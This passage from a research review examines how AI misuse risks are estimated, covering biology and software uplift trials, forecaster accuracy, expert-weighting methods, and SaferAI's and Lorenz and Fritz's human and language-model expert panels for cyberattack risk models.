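METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and employs one of the trial's senior authors, warns that such trials may understate models' real-world effect. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial. The forecasters were wrong about novices in the summer of 2025, but someone with more practice and a current model might do much better.

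Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues attribute to seeing both the trial result and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may therefore have been conformity.

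They also predicted the results of a repeat of the trial. For 2026, the median forecast success rate for novices with language models was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow for a forecast based on four successes in 77, which are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. It also allows for little improvement in the models. The forecasters had overestimated the first result, and may then have kept their next forecast too close to it.

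### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's own 2025 trial of uplift, with 16 software developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

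| | Expected or measured effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Result | 19% more |

All the groups got the direction of the effect wrong. The outside experts had read detailed information about the trial and stood to earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. The developers knew the work, and their forecasts of how long tasks would take were fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. But even after doing the tasks, they could not tell whether AI had saved them time.

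Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may be specific to experts working on large, mature projects they know well. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but the whole interval is far from the outside experts' forecasts.

METR (2026) published results in February from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger. The experts'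 forecasts of a saving of about 38% were badly wrong for early 2025 but may have been roughly right a year later.

Asking developers how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring their speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

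In both trials with published forecasts, experts expected too much uplift, whereas in the 2025 biology study they expected models to pass the virology test later than they did. These errors are compatible, since experts may underestimate how fast test scores rise and also overestimate how much a model with a given score helps someone with a real task. The overestimate may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters overestimate the effects of interventions in social science generally.

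The two trials give some reason to think that the panel in the Cybench pilot, which also inferred an effect on real work from a test score, made estimates that were too high for the models of the time. But two trials are very few, and in both the benefit depended on people, who had to carry out the lab work or check and correct the code. A current model can do much more of a cyberattack by itself, so estimates for current models may not need to be lowered by the same amount.

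### Forecasts that time can't settle

It took months to find out who was right about the trials, but it would take centuries to do the same for the risk of an epidemic. Suppose one panel puts that risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, and a year passes without an epidemic. The first panel gave this outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%, so the year's evidence favours the first panel by a factor of only 1.012. Even if the risk never changed, it would take about 250 such years for the evidence to favour the first panel by 20 to 1.

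Scoring the panels every year wouldn't help. In a year without an epidemic, whoever gave the lowest number gets the best Brier score, so a forecaster who said 0.005% beats one who said 0.3%, whatever the true risk is. An epidemic would favour the second panel by five to one, which is real but not overwhelming evidence. People might also argue for years about whether the outbreak was natural, a laboratory accident or an attack, and whether a language model contributed to it.

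The estimated increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is even harder to check because it compares the risk if models can match the virologists with the risk if they can't. After April 2025, only the first condition held.

This problem affects the whole field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI risk models with flood models, which insurers can check against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose. The same problem applies to forecasts made by AI models, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks, updated weekly.

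Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its assumptions about uplift with trial results. Active Site's experiment tests one step, whether novices can do the laboratory work. The other steps include someone wanting to cause an epidemic, obtaining the materials, avoiding detection and producing something that spreads. The forecasters evidently thought these mattered a great deal. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even if a panel predicted every laboratory trial correctly, its estimate of the epidemic risk could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

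### Choosing forecasters by their record

Another approach, used in Cooke's classical model, is to test forecasters on questions with known answers, called seed questions, and give more weight to those who do well. Researchers have disputed for decades whether this improves accuracy. In an early comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens, the method did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored both methods with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights. This favored performance weights, because experts chosen for their answers to a set of questions tend to do well on that set. In later comparisons that held back some seed questions for testing, performance weights have usually still done better, though less often.

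*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining expert forecasts, using data from 530 experts and 580 questions. The simplest method combines the experts' middle estimates with equal weights. Combining each expert's full range of uncertainty instead, and taking the median of the result, improved on this by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance as well raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke has an obvious interest in performance weighting, but even on these figures more than two-thirds of the gain came from asking experts for ranges, which requires no seed questions. The Cybench pilot asked for a single percentage rather than a range.

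Cooke (2026) reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' single-number forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts. The errors are so extreme that the average may not converge as more experts are added. This mainly matters for quantities with no upper limit, such as deaths or dollars of damage from a worm, because a probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. The biorisk studies report medians, which are much less sensitive to a few extreme answers.

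Performance weighting can also put almost all the weight on one or two experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found this in a simulation of the optimised version of the method, with eight experts and 20 seed questions. The forecasts lost little accuracy as long as a well-calibrated and informed expert remained. A regulator might still be uneasy about approving a model based largely on the judgment of one or two people who did well on 20 questions.

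No published AI risk panel appears to have used such weights. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes "simple calibration exercises", but only to prepare the experts. Parry and colleagues came closest. They ranked their respondents by accuracy on 12 questions with known outcomes and analysed the top fifth separately. This group of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Their median fell to 0.10% after they learned the trial's result.

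That's a modest change, and the best forecasters disagreed almost as much as the rest. The middle half of their first estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. The ranking is also fairly weak evidence of skill. All 12 questions were about the same trial, so anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them. Skill at predicting laboratory work may also help little in judging how many people want to start an epidemic.

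More trials would help with the first problem if the same forecasters kept answering, because each trial would supply new questions on a different subject. But such trials are slow. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

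## Nine cyber risk models with human and simulated experts

The Cybench pilot covered one step of one attack. SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine whole attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates damage in dollars per year, with and without AI. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one of the attacks, and a language model playing the experts produced the estimates for the other eight. Steve Barrett, first author of the Arcadia Impact paper, also worked on this study, which some papers cite under his name.

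### From a benchmark score to annual damage

SaferAI set out the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's categories allowed 560 combinations. The team dropped the unrealistic and repetitive ones and, with advice from four cybersecurity experts, kept nine.
2. Break the scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product, with one probability for each stage of the attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do.
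3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI is no real help to attackers. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a benchmark to serve as the indicator of AI ability for each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The human panel considered a scenario in which about ten criminals attack a small company with ransomware. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

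The baseline, which leaves out any effect of AI, already involves a lot of guesswork. Murray and colleagues started with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies this small. Of the groups left, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Each makes perhaps 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The most likely total is therefore 2,000 attempts a year, but combining the two ranges gives anything from 75 to 20,000.

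For each attempt, the most likely baseline figures are a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of reaching other machines, 80% of encrypting them and 30% of being paid. Multiplied together, these give about a 3% chance that an attempt ends in a ransom payment. Some errors in the baseline cancel out, because the team mainly report how many times greater the damage would be with AI. If there are 20 groups instead of ten, for example, the damage estimates with and without AI both double, and the ratio between them stays the same.

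A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, SaferAI gave one of them a scenario with 12 probabilities, three of which it had deliberately altered. The reviewer objected to all three, and SaferAI concluded that the process works. But SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. For example, SaferAI had raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. Without the warning, a reviewer might not have objected to that change.

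For the indicators, the team chose two from about two dozen cyber benchmarks: Cybench, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They matched every factor to one of the two, even those with little connection to hacking. So the experts had to infer from a technical task, for example, whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

As in the pilot, each question assumes that a given task is the hardest the model can solve, but real models can fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team used AI to rank its tasks from 1 to 47. The best agent on record, OpenAI's Codex running o3, had solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved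 only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the estimates for "current AI" describe a hypothetical model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

### Nine people and fifty questions

SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors in the ransomware scenario at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 quantities. For each quantity, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lay inside the range, and a written reason. They did this in each of two rounds, working in their own time, and met between rounds for an online workshop where superforecasters led a discussion of the experts' estimates.

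Some experts thought AI would bring in new attackers. Others replied that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting a gang to accept you, which isn't a technical problem. LockBit, once the most active gang, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed a lot about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. AI might find more damaging data or write more persuasive messages, but payment also depends on company policy, and the police have professional negotiators.

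The experts' estimates varied far more for counts and damages than for probabilities. For counts and damages, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already succeed at a step 70% of the time, AI can multiply that rate by about 1.4 at most, but an expert could estimate that it multiplies the number of attackers by 20.

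The team also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the stated range was and how far the best guess was from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the expert moved further from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when everyone agreed. That expert may have been overconfident or may have known something the others didn't, but there is no way to check which, because nobody knows the right answers.

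At least two sets of answers look like mistakes, which are easy to make in a questionnaire this long. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of difficulty.

This one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Covering all nine scenarios the same way would have taken 72 weeks of the same experts' spare time, or about 80 experts working in parallel. SaferAI had struggled to find nine experts. The team therefore turned to simulated experts.

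### Five personas for one model

The simulated panel consisted of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The Arcadia Impact paper had used 50 simulated experts. SaferAI had thousands of quantities to estimate and considered a panel of that size too slow and expensive, so it wrote fewer but more detailed profiles.

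For each question, the model first breaks the benchmark task into steps and infers what else an AI that can solve it could do. It then sets a plausible range, weighs the arguments, criticises its own estimate and gives a final answer with a range and a confidence level. The panel has only one round because adding a second in early trials didn't noticeably improve the estimates. This fits the evidence that copies of a single model gain little from reading one another's answers. Having only one round also makes the simulated panel closer to a survey than to a Delphi study.

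Some of the instructions may push the estimates down. The prompts printed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* include a reminder that an AI's errors slow attackers down and make failure more likely. The persona descriptions also contain biases, such as "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" in the defender's profile and "risk-averse" in the compliance officer's. If the panel then expects little from AI, it's hard to know how much of that is the model's own assessment. Running the panel again without these lines would be an easy way to find out.

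SaferAI tested the simulated experts before relying on them. They could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, they generally expected more uplift from more capable models, and their estimates moved in sensible directions when the team changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Their estimates and reasoning also agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts, presumably Group B in the Cybench pilot, which thought that solving puzzles showed little about real attacks. So the answers aren't arbitrary, but none of these tests compares an estimate with a known success rate. Finally, one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated panel's uplift estimates for implausible values. This probably caught only the worst errors, since the forewarned reviewer had objected only mildly to a probability 35 points above the original.

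### From three guesses to a distribution

The simulation needs a probability distribution for every factor, which the program fits to each expert's answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For counts and dollar amounts it uses a PERT distribution, a related curve that runs from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b* and peaks at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is

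(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose an expert's best guess is that five groups will carry out a certain attack, and the expert is certain the number is between 2 and 20. The mean is (2 + 4 × 5 + 20) / 6 = 7. It is higher than the best guess because the number could be much higher than five but only a little lower.

If the expert is only 90% confident in the range from 2 to 20, the program has to extend the curve beyond it. Splitting the remaining 10% evenly between the two sides moves the ends to roughly 0.7 and 35. This raises the mean by a third, to about 9, even though the expert's low, best and high figures haven't changed. It is uncomfortable for the stated confidence to have this much influence, because people are often poor judges of their own confidence.

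The program then picks an expert at random, with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves disagreements that would otherwise be averaged out. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 10 attempts each, and another expects 100 groups to make 100 attempts each. Half the runs then give 100 attacks and half give 10,000, with a mean of 5,050. If the program chose an expert separately for each factor, half the runs would give 1,000 attacks, which neither expert expects, and the mean would fall to 3,025.

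The mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. If eight experts' answers imply $1 million of damage and the ninth's imply $100 million, the mean is $12 million. A reader who saw only the mean would think the panel expected 12 times as much damage as eight of its nine members did.

### Small gaps that multiply

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of counts and damages were often lower, by up to 70%.

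The risk model multiplies its factors, so gaps that might each seem tolerable in such an uncertain subject compound. If the simulated panel's figures for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each half the human panel's, its total is an eighth of the human one. If each of the six probabilities is also 6% lower, the total falls by another 31%, to about a twelfth. If the three quantities were instead each 70% lower, the largest reported gap, the total would be one thirty-seventh of the human panel's even if the probabilities matched exactly.

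The totals did differ by a factor of about this size. Human experts expected AI to increase the damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. For current AI, the humans expected more damage even though the comparison favoured agreement, since they were considering a model that was weaker on the Cybench benchmark. The nearest Cybench task the human panel had considered took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the simulated panel's task took 43 minutes.

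Murray and colleagues think the simulated panel's totals may be systematically too low. That would follow if the human estimates were accurate, but there are reasons to doubt them. The mean of the human distribution lies above the middle half of its simulated outcomes, so a small share of very high outcomes raises it substantially. One or two of the nine experts could account for most of those outcomes. Human forecasters also overestimated uplift in the laboratory and software trials. On the other hand, the simulated experts had instructions that encouraged caution. At least one panel is badly wrong about the total, but the comparison doesn't show which.

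The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the human experts did. They may have had good reasons to agree, but all five were personas of one model, which could also explain the agreement. As the AI in the question became more capable, the human panel's distribution had a longer tail of very high damage, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such an AI. The simulated panel's uncertainty showed no clear pattern and was lowest for current AI.

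For some factors, the simulated experts gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one. This can't be right, because the AI in the question can also solve all the easier tasks. One possible reason is that the model judged how relevant the latest task was to the attack and gave too little weight to the others. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them keep their estimates in order. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may also have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they did in their ranking, but even then, an AI that can solve more tasks shouldn't be less useful to an attacker.

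Lorenz and Fritz have since put SaferAI's questions to their own language-model panel, although Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study.

### Results for the nine attacks

The table shows whether the risk models put expected damage above or below the baseline when attackers have the best AI of late 2025.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
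| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing and selling logins | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware, small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| State-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
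| State-level hackers | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

Expected damage would be higher still with an AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. Models have since solved Cybench, but this setting also assumes an AI that can find the hardest flaws in BountyBench.

It's odd that better tools would reduce the damage from two of the attacks. In their written reasons, the simulated experts cited "operational friction", meaning that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the prompts included an instruction for the simulated experts to allow for it.

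Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baseline ranges are often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to answer with narrower, more symmetrical ones. For example, the baseline for the number of ransomware groups has a low of 1, a best guess of 10 and a high of 40. If these are the ends and peak of a PERT distribution, its mean is 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will slightly increase the number might give a best guess of 11 and a range from 8 to 14, which has a mean of 11. This raises the best guess by 10% but lowers the expected number of groups by 19%. The same effect would make a real increase look smaller wherever the baseline is lopsided in this way.

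The team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it changed. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate by half, the logarithms of 2 and 1.5 are 0.69 and 0.41, so the number of attackers accounts for 63% of the change. No factor consistently contributed most across the nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed most, because the simulated experts predicted that attacking more often would increase the chance of being caught.

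Two pairs of scenarios were designed to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets. In the ransomware models there was no clear sign of this, as more groups attacked small companies but few more attacked large ones. In the sabotage models, AI that could solve both benchmarks drew more attackers towards the major power company, but successful attacks rose less there than at the regional one.

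Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They believe the results can still support comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Such comparisons are reliable only if the errors are similar for the things being compared, and here they probably aren't. The simulated experts agreed with the humans on probabilities but gave much lower figures for counts and damages. If the humans were right, the Shapley values understate the contributions of the number of attackers and the size of the damage. The effect of narrow ranges also varies between scenarios, so even the ranking of the nine attacks is doubtful.

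The estimates have other gaps that matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't respond with better defences. They also leave out new kinds of attack, and the nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to a model's total cyber risk.

### Asking experts for the total

A simpler approach would be to show experts an AI model, tell them everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. In a public exchange with SaferAI's researchers, a critic of the nine risk models argued that this would give more accurate totals.

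One of the critic's reasons is that experts could use much richer evidence than two benchmark scores. They could also account for how people react. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it. Defenders who are losing money will spend more on security, and the easiest victims will eventually run out. Any of these effects could change the total damage more than a better estimate of one attack step would, but SaferAI's models don't represent them directly. For example, if AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits attract 50% more attackers, the damage triples. A model that treats the two factors as unrelated would show only a doubling, unless the experts had already included the new attackers in their estimate of the number of attackers.

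The critic also doubted that agreement on narrow questions is worth much. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The organisers settle that question for them by building the model, so the results don't show the disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. They also cited older research in which people estimated a quantity more accurately after breaking it into parts, but conceded that they don't know whether this gain remains once the parts are recombined. Their main worry about a broad question is that each expert would imagine a different attack. Even in the pilot, panellists had read questions about a single step in different ways. Defenders and test designers also want to know which steps AI helps with most, and an overall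 total wouldn't show this. The model could include links between factors, but experts would have to estimate those as well.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes part of the critic's case, acknowledging that any list of steps will miss some routes that an expert's overall judgment might have taken into account. Experts may also have different mechanisms in mind for different steps, in which case the combined figure describes no coherent attack. SaferAI's rule is to stop splitting a step when the split would add more error than it removes, but the team has to judge when that is.

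The critic seems right that a fixed list of factors predicts a total poorly when attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. But experts who estimate totals directly can also be far off. In GovAI's worm survey, experts expected at least ten times as much annual damage as past worms imply, even without further progress in AI. The detailed models are more useful for locating a disagreement. If two experts differ tenfold on the total, their answers to the 50 questions show whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about what the AI can do.

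SaferAI would like to use both methods and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones, but hasn't had the time or money. A trial of the two methods wouldn't need to involve AI. One group of experts could estimate last year's ransomware losses among companies of a certain size directly, while another estimated the separate factors, and the organisers could compare both totals with the records. Many victims keep attacks secret, so the records are poor, but they should be good enough to expose a tenfold error.

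Outsiders could check at least one of the risk models' predictions. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one model implies that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for companies that track these groups to see. If they see no increase, the model probably needs revising, although police action or better defences could also keep the number of attacks down.

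## Tests of language-model panels in 2026

SaferAI could check its simulated experts only against human estimates, which might have been wrong. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz looked for stronger tests. They gave language-model panels questions with known answers, then reran SaferAI's studies and an earlier one about melting ice sheets. Their main panels used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

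### A Delphi study without people

Scalable Delphi runs the rounds of a Delphi study with language models in every role. Five panellists with different personas each give an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. A mediator model writes an anonymous summary between rounds, and the program takes the mean or median of the final answers.

For the cyber questions, Lorenz and Fritz adapted SaferAI's five personas. Their GPT-5.1 panel answered the ransomware questions in 11 minutes for about $11, while SaferAI's human panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that price, an analyst can rerun the whole study after rewording a question, removing a piece of evidence or swapping the model.

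Nobody can observe the true uplift from a model, so Lorenz and Fritz look for ways the estimates could fail. A reliable panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers. Its estimates should also improve when it gets relevant evidence and get worse when it loses it. Lorenz and Fritz treat failure on either test as disqualifying, and count agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons only as supporting evidence.

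### Guessing a hidden score

The known answers came from the cyber benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, AI agents write code to exploit 1,507 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with a description of each agent, and asked for the missing number. BountyBench scores agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, so for that benchmark they hid one of an agent's three scores.

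Across the three benchmarks, the two main models' predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The correlation between predicted and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

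Memory probably explains little of the models' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state Cybench scores without seeing any other results, GPT-5.1 was off by 19 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13. Given the other results, both were off by less than five points.

Hiding the names of the agents and the benchmark removed most of the accuracy. The table gives the correlation within each type of task.

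| Benchmark | Names hidden | Names and descriptions shown |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The set-up produces the negative correlations. A panel that knows nothing about the hidden agent will guess close to the average of the others. Hiding the best agent lowers that average and hiding the worst raises it, so the panel guesses lower when the true value is high and higher when it is low. Someone who always answered with the exact average of the others would get a correlation of −1 on Cybench and CyberGym. Lorenz and Fritz are right to read these results as noise.

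The 0.71 for BountyBench deserves more attention than the benchmark's overall correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. Agents are much better at patching flaws than at finding them. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, patched 87.5% and detected 5%. A panel can therefore get a high overall correlation largely by identifying which type of task is easier. The panel did noticeably worse at distinguishing strong agents from weak ones within one type of task.

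### How close the test is to a real attack

In this test, for example, one panellist estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% by placing it between o3-mini, which scored 22.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 60%. This method is sensible when other models' scores are known. A panel estimating uplift cannot use it, because nobody has measured success rates for a range of crime groups.

The largest deviation on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the panel. Developers face the same situation whenever they write a safety case for a new frontier model.

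The panel also predicts only how well an agent solves benchmark exercises, whereas the two groups in the Cybench pilot disagreed about how much that ability would help a criminal. A panel that couldn't predict benchmark scores would be hard to trust with more difficult questions, so the test is useful, but passing it is weak evidence that a panel can judge how scores translate into real attacks.

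Lorenz and Fritz also did not test the Delphi part of the method here. They used a single round, with no summary and no revision, so it remains unknown whether a second round makes the estimates more accurate, at least on these questions.

The panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as confidence intervals, but a risk model needs something similar. SaferAI's simulation, for example, builds a probability distribution from each expert's range and stated confidence. An analyst who treated the panellists' ranges as 90% intervals would expect the true score to fall outside them 10% of the time, but it fell outside 20% to 61% of the time. These questions had plenty of comparable data, so ranges for uplift are unlikely to be any better.

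The average predictions were much better calibrated than the ranges. Lorenz and Fritz grouped the predictions into bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the average true rate. The gap was 1.6 to 4.1 points for the two main models. On Cybench and BountyBench, each score is based on only 40 tasks, so even a perfectly calibrated panel could show gaps of that size by chance. CyberGym has enough tasks to show a small error that is not due to chance.

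### Siding with one human group

On the five questions from the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher.

The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of Group A, closer than Group B was. But that puts it at least 11.6 points from Group B, so it matched one side of an unresolved disagreement between experts. SaferAI's own simulated experts, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also closely matched one human group, presumably Group B. If so, a developer could get either group's answer by choosing the model.

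A series of five rising numbers is also easy to match. Answering 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, without considering malware at all, gives numbers that differ from Group A's final averages by only 3.5 points, less than GPT-5.1's do. These answers were chosen with hindsight, so the comparison isn't fair, but future comparisons should include a simple rule fixed in advance, as the benchmark test did.

The models and the humans differed most on the third task, for which the models gave 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. The human experts had pointed out that this task took teams a long time without being especially hard. The models may have treated the long solve time as a sign of difficulty. Each model panellist could also see its earlier estimates, so the models may have raised their answers with each new task, as some human panellists felt inclined to do.

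### From 27 crime groups to 175

In the ransomware study, both language-model panels stayed close to the human medians on most of the probabilities but diverged from them on the counts. The table gives the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest task in the questionnaire. The last row is the product of the two above it, a cruder estimate than a simulation would give.

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
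|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% below the human total, while Opus 4.1's is 13 times the human total. In SaferAI's cyber report, simulated experts had given lower counts than humans, and the researchers suspected that such panels understate the risk. The Opus panel's much higher total suggests that the low counts were specific to one model and its prompts.

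The written reasons don't explain the gap. In the final round, every panellist on both models named limits on growth, such as police action, a saturated market and the number of affiliates that ransomware gangs can take on, but they drew very different numbers from the same argument. GPT-5.1 described an AI that solves the whole benchmark as a nearly senior assistant for writing exploits, while Opus 4.1 wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects".

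Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label 1,862 written reasons, from humans and models, by the patterns of argument they contained. Once the panel and the question were known, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. One of the main attractions of simulated experts is that anyone can inspect their reasoning, but for the estimates that were counts, someone who inspected all of it would have little basis for choosing between 27 groups and 175.

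### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Inspection worked much better on another question. In the worksheet for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and the ransom they pay is $550,000. Panellists had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. SaferAI's risk model already has a separate factor for the chance of payment, so its input should be $550,000. With both language models, four of the five panellists started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Using that number would count the 30% twice and cut the estimated ransom damage by 70%.

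The language models' reading arguably fits the literal wording better, but all the human experts had understood what the model needed. A similar difference in interpretation might explain why simulated experts in SaferAI's cyber report gave quantities up to 70% below the human ones, though this may be a coincidence. It would be easy to check.

The problem was not visible in the Opus panel's written reasons, which referred only to "modest increases" and the like. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer.

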